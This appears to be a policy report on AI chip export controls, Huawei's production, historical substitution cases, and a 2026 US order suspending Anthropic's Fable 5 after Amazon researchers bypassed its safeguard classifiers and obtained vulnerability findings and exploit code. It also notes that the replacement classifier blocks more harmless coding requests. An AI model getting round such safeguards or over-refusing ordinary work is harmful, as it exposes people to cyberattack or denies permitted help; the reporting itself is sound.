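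Software determines how much of a chip's speed its users get. Nvidia has refined its CUDA software through years of feedback from leading AI companies, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. In September 2026 leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips and used domestic ones more for running finished models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

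### Huawei's output and where its parts come from

Huawei's production has grown quickly. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder, estimated that Huawei made about 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI has a similar estimate for 2025 and expects 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Most of Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output of computing power at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range, the figure is 6 per cent.

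The early growth is also weak evidence about Chinese manufacturing. Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. Its main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies. Even if every chip from 2024 and 2025 had needed two, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million, so the stockpile could in principle have supplied all of them. SMIC did make some of the dies, but it probably learned less from those two years than the output figures suggest.

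SMIC's capacity has since become less of a problem. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of that year and 80,000 in 2027. It estimated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows that the main shortage is now memory.

| Chip | Estimated units, 2026 | Source of memory |
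|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Ordinary memory, available in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips use foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the controls of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Chinese firms also stocked up on lithography machines. The Dutch government introduced controls on advanced DUV machines in June 2023 but let ASML keep shipping under licence until January 2024, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. Controls announced long in advance can therefore take years to have an effect, and anyone assessing them early may mistake production that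 relies on stockpiles for self-sufficiency.

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch estimates that its output would stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. It breaks the gap into two factors, the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese memory production should thus catch up considerably, but improvements in Nvidia's chips will offset most of that gain. The estimate leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which account for half of Huawei's production this year. Huawei's published plans include no such chips after the 950PR, though it could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

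### Weaker chips in larger systems

Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT, and Epoch expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times next year. The Ascend 970 should be Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, and it should arrive in late 2028.

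The gap is smaller for work that depends on moving data, such as generating text. At the prices Epoch assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This partly explains how Chinese companies can run models on domestic chips even though they would rather not use those chips for training.

Huawei also compensates by connecting more chips. Its new SuperPoD links up to 8,192, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though distant chips in the SuperPoD share connections that may become congested. Epoch considers connecting chips Huawei's most competitive area but says Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge it. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C, and that the next generation, the Ascend 960, is three quarters ahead of schedule (City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates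 Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026)). It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing tight supplies of components, so a lack of demand is not holding it back.

A small share of Nvidia's output can still be a lot of computing. Suppose one Chinese developer got a tenth of Huawei's 2026 production, or 88,000 H100 equivalents, and ran them at the speed SK Telecom planned for its H200s. It could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in

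5 × 10²⁶ / (88,000 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or just under six months. This is optimistic, because half the chips lack HBM and DeepSeek's experience suggests that the software would waste much of their speed. But if the aim of denial is to keep China from ever training a model as capable as Grok 4, rather than to keep it behind the leaders, 4 per cent of Nvidia's output may already be too much.

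### The H200s that Beijing held back

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, American officials had come to think that selling China an older chip while withholding newer ones could slow its push for independence. They had thus accepted much of the substitution argument.

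The terms were fairly strict. They limited shipments to half the quantity shipped to American customers, required independent testing in the United States and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on chips that passed through the country (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). By May the US government had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had been delivered, partly because the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). The first deliveries came in August under Chinese import licences granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

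In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report published by CNA (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). That number comes from two unnamed people and may be too high. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so by computing power the stockpile would equal roughly two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year. At $25,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia earned from such sales to China in the quarter to October. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

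Chinese companies still wanted the chips. Several large internet companies each got about 10,000. By the end of October, the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). Beijing reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese processors to run their models. It was protecting domestic chipmakers' sales for running models, which their chips could already do, while allowing some foreign chips for training because domestic ones couldn't do that work.

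The episode shows that resuming sales does not necessarily restore dependence. Chinese manufacturers are now guaranteed demand by their own government as well as by American export controls, and Washington can lift only the controls.

### Did the controls speed up substitution?

Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced AI chips. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies' share of the country's AI chip market to rise from less than half in 2025 to 86 per cent in 2030, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*. Buyers who had ignored Huawei while they could get better chips became its customers, and some of them, including DeepSeek, now give it feedback on its designs. Epoch thinks this could start a cycle in which better software attracts more demanding users, who expose more problems for Huawei to fix.

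Cremean concludes that controls on AI hardware may bring marginal short-term benefits but be counterproductive overall. Chatham House makes a related argument about adaptation, citing DeepSeek's cheap and competitive models and Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone that appeared in 2023 despite American restrictions. Engineers found ways around a shortage in both cases, but this does not show that the shortage had little effect. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

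Defenders of the controls reply that China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 aimed to produce 70 per cent of core components and materials at home within ten years. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips and released CANN in 2018, before the United States blacklisted the company in May 2019.

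These dates show that the policy was not a response to the chip controls. Yet eight years after the fund began, Chinese AI companies still bought almost exclusively from Nvidia. The chip controls probably did more to change those companies' behaviour than a decade of official encouragement had. Meanwhile, the controls on machines and memory limited what Chinese chipmakers could sell them. Together, the controls seem to have raised Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market while reducing China's total computing power.

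The November 2026 rule bars Chinese chip designers from using foreign manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. SMIC will gain customers as a result, but Huawei may have to compete with these designers for SMIC's production lines.

### Effects on controlled firms and their suppliers

Econometric studies can compare firms affected by export controls with similar unaffected firms. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) linked American suppliers to Chinese customers that BIS had restricted. Around the announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would predict. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value and the group lost about $130 billion, which implies roughly 150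 firms. The suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that BIS had not restricted. The study found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The controls therefore opened more of the Chinese market to local makers of substitutes than the legal text required, and reduced the income that American firms use to fund research.

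Cao, de Nicola, Mattoo and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?* that Chinese firms under US sanctions produced fewer and lower-quality patents, mainly because they worked less with inventors in the United States. This is evidence against the idea that denying a firm supply makes it more inventive. But patents measure new ideas better than they measure production, and a firm can learn to make a seven-year-old design at scale without patenting much. Unsanctioned Chinese rivals could also benefit from a sanctioned firm's losses.

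### Russia and Iran

China has a very large market, its own chip factories and a long-standing electronics industry. Russia and Iran are examples of states that lost supply without these advantages.

Russia's largest AI developers had built up their computing power before 2022. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March of that year. Three supercomputers that the internet company Yandex put into service in 2021 together contained nearly 3,800 Nvidia A100s, about as much computing power as 1,200 H100s. Yandex trained its 100-billion-parameter model YaLM on 800 A100s over 65 days and published it in June 2022. The state-controlled bank Sber, whose GigaChat is the other leading Russian model, also built its supercomputers from Nvidia machines.

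Denying Russia foreign chips has not led it to develop an accelerator industry. Russian companies designed ordinary processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but TSMC made them and stopped after the invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 a Russian centre announced a domestic lithography machine for 350-nanometre chips, a standard that leading manufacturers reached in the mid-1990s. Herman Gref, the head of Sber, has called GPUs the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. Russia has instead bought foreign chips through intermediaries. Bloomberg found that one Indian pharmaceutical company exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. If each had eight accelerators, the servers would have contained almost 8,900 in total. Yandex also based one of its 2025 models on weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

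Iran has been under a near-total American trade embargo since 1995 and still imports the chips it uses for AI. Researchers in Tehran made PersianMind, a Persian and English language model published in 2024, by adapting Meta's Llama 2 on four Nvidia RTX 3090 gaming graphics cards. Iran may have larger systems that have not been described publicly, but it has no known domestic accelerator after three decades without legal supply.

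Iran did build a large drone industry under the same embargo. Its Shahed attack drones use small engines and commercial electronics, and investigators who took apart drones shot down in Ukraine found many American components. A drone maker can build a useful weapon from parts that distributors sell by the thousand, whereas an accelerator maker needs a factory that very few companies in the world can build.

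### Could a smaller state repeat China's path?

Money is one obstacle to domestic production. The third phase of China's semiconductor fund, announced in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. By comparison, South Korea's proposed Frontier AI project would cost about $3.4 billion, which is large for a national programme. A small state also has too few customers to keep a leading chip factory busy, so its manufacturer would have to export, but foreign buyers have no reason to choose a worse chip.

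South Korea is better placed than almost any other country. Samsung manufactures advanced processors, Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory that Huawei lacks, and Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design accelerators. South Korea could plausibly replace Nvidia's chips with its own for some purposes, which would free it from dependence on one company. But its factories need ASML's lithography machines and American tools, so Korean accelerators would fall under the foreign direct product rule and South Korea would still need American permission.

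Even ASML, which makes the most difficult machine, is not self-sufficient. It makes its EUV light source in San Diego and builds the machines under an American licence. Dylan interviewed former US and Dutch officials about the negotiations over DUV exports and found that the US held back mainly to preserve the alliance. None of the Americans gave Dutch retaliation as a reason. This is one case, based on participants' recollections, but it suggests that owning an indispensable part of the supply chain protects a small state less than governments hope.

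Designing chips is more realistic than manufacturing them. A country could design an accelerator for running models, where using a less advanced manufacturing process matters less than it does for training, and have it made abroad. That would cut costs and develop skills, but the foreign manufacturer could still stop deliveries.

### Buying from China instead

A government that cannot make its own chips may soon have a second foreign supplier. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has bid to send 2,008 Ascend chips to Egypt, and that the US State Department is assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. If the Ascend chips matched the average performance of Huawei's 2026 production, they would provide as much computing power as about 1,200 H100s, or Yandex's three supercomputers combined.

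Malaysia has considered Huawei's 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), but had not announced a decision by September 2026. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that choosing it would be the first known case of a foreign government officially picking Chinese accelerators over American ones. American officials warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate US export regulations, so buyers run some risk of American penalties. But the new licence requirement for American chips in Malaysia makes Huawei's chips more attractive.

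Huawei can't yet supply many large customers. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre, half of Epoch's estimate for that chip's total production in 2026. Huawei could, however, supply small national programmes, since one per cent of its 2026 production would be 15,000 chips, enough for seven projects the size of the Egyptian one. Beijing could therefore win over several governments while diverting few chips from its own developers, if it considered the influence worth it.

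For the buyer, this replaces one dependence with another. Egypt would need Huawei for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips, and might have to wait behind Chinese customers. But it would have two suppliers to bargain with. For Washington, a Huawei data centre means less visibility as well as lost sales. Other buyers could also resist American conditions by threatening to go to Huawei, even if they didn't intend to.

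### Satellites

Dylan reports that American officials who considered forcing ASML to comply worried that allies would "design out" US components. This had happened before with satellites.

| Product | Start | First substitute | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European satellite navigation | European Commission proposes Galileo, 1999 | Initial services, December 2016 | 17 years |
| Communications satellites without controlled US parts | Stricter US export rules, March 1999 | Apstar 6, April 2005 | 6 years |
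| Turkish armed drones | Turkey seeks American drones, about 2008 | Bayraktar TB2 fires a guided weapon in a test, December 2015 | 7 years |

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate than the military ones. European governments worried about relying on a system that the American military controlled, and they continued with Galileo, their own system, even after the deliberate errors ended. Like GPS, Galileo has open signals that are free to anyone, and most phones now use both. The United States kept its users but lost the ability to leave Europe without satellite navigation. It also kept some influence over Galileo, because the EU agreed in 2004 to a signal design that would let American forces jam Galileo locally without jamming their own military signal. A rival would have been very unlikely to accept that design.

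The 1999 export rules came after American satellite companies helped China investigate rocket failures. Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the dual-use list to the munitions list, so even allied buyers needed a State Department licence, as they would for a weapon. The European manufacturer Alcatel, later Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites supposedly free of controlled American parts so that it could sell them with fewer conditions. The first, Apstar 6, went into orbit on a Chinese rocket. China also began exporting complete satellites, such as one for Nigeria in 2007 that came with a launch and a Chinese loan.

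The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied against the rules, put the American share of commercial satellite exports at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005. Some of that fall presumably had other causes, because the period starts four years before the rules and includes the collapse of the telecoms boom. European manufacturers had also not fully replaced American components. In 2013 Thales Alenia gave up its line after it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly classified components in the satellites. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list in 2014 but kept the ban on exports to China. By then the rules had been in place for fifteen years and had mainly burdened allies, whose manufacturers had become established competitors.

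### Armed drones

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier states, members normally refuse to export drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The United States applied this strictly to its large armed drones. Turkey wanted them for its campaign against Kurdish militants but could not get congressional support, and it developed its own. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the agreement's presumption of refusal does not cover it.

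Turkey still imported important parts for its TB2 drones. After the drones played a prominent role in Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia, Canada suspended exports of their camera and targeting system. Within about a month, Turkey had tested a weapon with a domestic replacement. It could move this quickly because a Turkish company had already been developing the replacement, so the suspension gave a finished or nearly finished product its first big customer.

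China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold armed drones to several governments that the United States had refused, including Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones after China started exporting them in about 2011. The paper counts 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, most of them from China.

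Both new suppliers sold with fewer restrictions than the United States. From 2015, American policy required buyers of armed drones to accept monitoring and promise to use them in line with international law. Chinese sellers asked for little of this, and the Emirates operated Chinese-made drones in Libya despite a UN arms embargo. Turkey sold TB2s to Ethiopia during its civil war. In January 2022, a drone strike there on a camp for displaced people killed more than 50 civilians. The United States relaxed its own policy in 2018 and 2020, partly to win back customers.

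The looser conditions on Chinese drone sales did not always make up for the drones' poorer quality. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019, a few years after buying them. Buyers of Huawei chips could also regret their purchases if the software proves too difficult to use, and some might return to American suppliers and accept American terms.

Drones are also much easier to substitute than accelerators. Turkey could buy the TB2's engine from Austria and its cameras from Canada while it developed replacements, so the drone was flying and selling before the whole supply chain was Turkish. Huawei similarly relied on TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory, but those stocks are nearly gone and it has nobody else to buy EUV machines from.

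## Export controls on access to models

A country that cannot buy or make enough accelerators can still use a foreign frontier model over a network. Until June 2026, US export controls on AI did not restrict this access, because they covered only chips, chipmaking machines and, from January 2025, model weights. That June, the Commerce Department extended them to the use of a running model. Chatham House had recommended this kind of control two months earlier, as one of several layers.

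### The 2025 control on weights

Anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can skip training, the expensive part of building it. The AI Diffusion Rule therefore added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The entry would have covered the leading American models of 2025, such as Grok 4, but hardly any models from national programmes.

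BIS exempted open-weight models. According to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, it did so because nobody can contain a model's distribution after its developer has published it. The exemption had the odd result that a company would have needed a licence to send secret weights to a foreign data centre, but not to publish equally powerful weights for the whole world.

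The export control entry for model weights would have made little difference to foreign customers, who send text to a model and receive text back but never receive its weights. A control on weights affects companies that want to host copies abroad and foreign employees who handle the weights.

The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026, but the Commerce Department did not rely on it when acting against Anthropic in June.

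### From a safeguard bypass to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without such safeguards.

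Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie reports that officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

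Accounts conflict on what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays this version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

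The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The order restricted access by nationality, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. A Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle lost the right to use Fable 5, while an American in Toronto kept it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many requests also came through business software with the model built in, and a legal guide on Mondaq points out that compliance checks for such software have to cover everyone whose questions it passes on. Anthropic switched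 off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, which remained unavailable for a few more days.

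The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the letter lifting them, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and confine Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

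### Is access an export?

The June letter cited two legal grounds, according to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

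The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic objection is that using a model over a network may not be an export at all. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government could be trying to control.

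| Controlled item | Fit with export law | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, since the file is the technology | Foreign employees who handle the file, but not ordinary users |
| Particular answers | Arguable, if an answer is necessary to develop or use a controlled item | Users who ask for such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Doubtful under earlier BIS guidance | Every foreign user |

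In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives neither technology nor source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access. The vote does not settle what the 2018 Act means.

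The government's best reply is probably that access could amount to releasing the technology if a customer can reproduce a model's abilities by training a copy on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, this is doubtful because of how the regulations treat ordinary software. Companies usually distribute programs as object code, which machines can run but people can hardly read. Showing object code to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

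This comparison works better for foreigners in the United States than for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country can be an export. For customers abroad, the objection depends on the fact that they receive only the program's answers and no part of the program itself.

Rozenshtein's argument about answers avoids the problem because an answer does reach the user. An answer with information needed to use a controlled hacking tool, for example, might itself be controlled technology. But this would justify blocking certain answers, whereas the letter covered whole models. To defend a total ban on these grounds, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

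Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later. A court now has less reason to rule on it, so the legal question may stay open until there is another order.

### What the shutdown achieved

The order could delay foreign attackers by nineteen days at most, and only those who needed Fable 5. Anthropic gave the exploit task from the Amazon report to eight other models, and all eight produced the same demonstration. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

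What matters for the delay is how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. Let h be the expected daily harm from attackers who use the bypass, and a the harm the same attackers would do with the next best model. The shutdown then prevented harm of

(h − a) × 19.

If other models do the job equally well, h − a is close to zero, however alarming the bypass looks by itself.

The government could still answer that h was uncertain on 12 June. Fable 5 contains all the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and someone might have widened the bypass until it reached them. Anthropic had found no such universal bypass but thought one was likely to be discovered eventually. Taking the model offline removed that risk while Anthropic's engineers worked on a fix. It is much less clear that they needed a worldwide shutdown to train a better classifier.

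The order barely changed the capability gap between the United States and China, because it did not affect Chinese models and left Anthropic's older models available. But it left allied defenders with less access than American ones. American infrastructure operators regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for Project Glasswing's international partners. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, but British users lost access to it along with everyone else.

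The order mostly hurt the United States and its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work stopped in the middle of tasks. The first letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Some are permanent residents or citizens, whom the order did not cover, but it could still have kept out engineers needed to repair the safeguards. The order has ended, but the new classifier still blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

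The government gained more visibility into Anthropic, which promised it early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with its evaluators, and threat reports before publication. But Anthropic can no longer monitor customers who switch to a downloaded model. For Fable 5, that monitoring includes keeping customers' data for 30 days so that the company can investigate attacks.

### Speed and missing criteria

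The strongest argument for the letter is speed. A general rule normally involves months of public notice and comment, while a letter binds the company as soon as it arrives. If a model with serious hacking ability had really lost its safeguards, a rule would have come far too late. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of pleading with Anthropic.

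Critics mostly object to how the government used its power. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the fastest and least accountable tool the administration had. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes such improvisation to the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law.

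Without published criteria, Anthropic could not know how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop, because nobody can yet make a model that is impossible to trick. The company did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

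Suspicion of favouritism was hard to avoid. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that, in the lawsuits that followed, one court blocked a key measure against the company and another upheld a separate one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. None of this proves a political motive, but without published criteria, the government has trouble showing that it would have treated another company the same way.

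The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to Congress within 48 hours, and renew any emergency order after 30 days. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days. Published criteria and a notice period would have made more difference. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could put models of concern in a temporary category of the control list, 0Y521, with technical thresholds. That would take longer to prepare than a letter, but it would apply equally to all developers.

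### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments quickly concluded that they could not rely on American models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Allies had particular reason to object, because the order treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence agency.

There is much less evidence that the order changed what governments spend. Britain, which is sometimes given as an example, had already pledged £1.1 billion for AI hardware, including £150 million to buy chips from British companies, according to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions*. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the controls on Mythos when he argued for making AI chips at home, which strengthened his case for an existing plan.

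South Korea is the case where export controls most plausibly affected spending, since its government cited them shortly before it proposed the Frontier AI project. However, the project arose partly from a worry about cyber defence that dates from April, two months before the June order. The order probably made the project easier to justify, but South Korea might well have proposed it anyway.

Graylin and Rosenwasser see several model releases as a direct response. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised its borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Developers cannot plan and train a model in two days, so the order can have influenced only the timing and advertising of the first two releases.

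The same caution applies to the claim that the order pushed customers towards Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published that figure on the day Fable 5 returned, so most of the rise must have happened before the order. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, believes European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. That seems likely, but price and the freedom to run a model privately were already drawing them away.

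National programmes were also growing quickly before June, so the order is better understood as having strengthened a trend than as having started one.

### Use of the power after June

The June order was arguably an aberration. It applied to one company already in a dispute with the administration, and it lasted less than three weeks. No second public order against a model seems to have followed by the start of December 2026. The general rule on remote access that BIS wrote in November covered chips and servers but not models.

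The government has limited access to models without a formal order. On 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, the government requested this limit, and the company called it a short-term step. Graylin and Rosenwasser identify the release as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and treat the request as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

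By July, an article in Tech Policy Press was describing this as a de facto licensing regime. That goes somewhat further than the June executive order, which disclaims mandatory licensing and asks developers to give agencies up to 30 days with a model, according to Compliance Week. But a developer that saw Anthropic's models become unavailable in an evening has a strong reason to agree to such a request. For a ministry in Seoul or Paris, it makes little difference whether a model is unavailable because of an order or a request. A request may even be worse, since it leaves no legal act for a customer to challenge in court.

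BIS can also still impose requirements by letter. The November rule lets it apply the new data-centre requirement by informing a company that its chips present an unacceptable risk, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For models, its power to use such letters now rests on the interpretation of the law it adopted in June, which no court is known to have endorsed. The letters are normally confidential, and the public learned of the June letter because Anthropic announced it. A later letter might not become known for some time if the recipient complied quietly.

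Users who switched to a Chinese supplier could still lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that China has its own export controls and could restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. It could stop its companies from publishing new weights, though foreign users would keep the ones they already had.

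## Transfer through open weights, distillation and people

Model weights, model outputs and engineers' experience can all reach a national programme without a shipment that customs could inspect. Export controls legally cover some of these transfers, but officials rarely see them happen.

### Adapting a published model

A team that starts from open weights usually trains the model further in two stages. In continued training, the model keeps learning to predict the next word fragment, using a large amount of new text, for example in Greek or Kazakh. In fine-tuning, the team trains it on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, so that it responds as users want.

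The table uses the usual rule of thumb for training compute to estimate how much cheaper this is than starting from scratch. It assumes a base model with 70 billion weights, chips running at the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, and a price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Job | Training text | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1, from scratch | 10 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 million | $4.3 million |
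| Continued training | 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 30,000 | $90,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | $90 |

These figures exclude salaries, data and failed runs, which can easily cost more than the final run. A programme that adapts a model still needs good text in its own language and people to write or check the example answers.

Fine-tuning also needs less memory if engineers freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. In low-rank adaptation, the addition to a matrix of, say, 8,192 by 8,192 numbers is the product of two thin matrices, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Engineers therefore train about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or 0.4 per cent as many.

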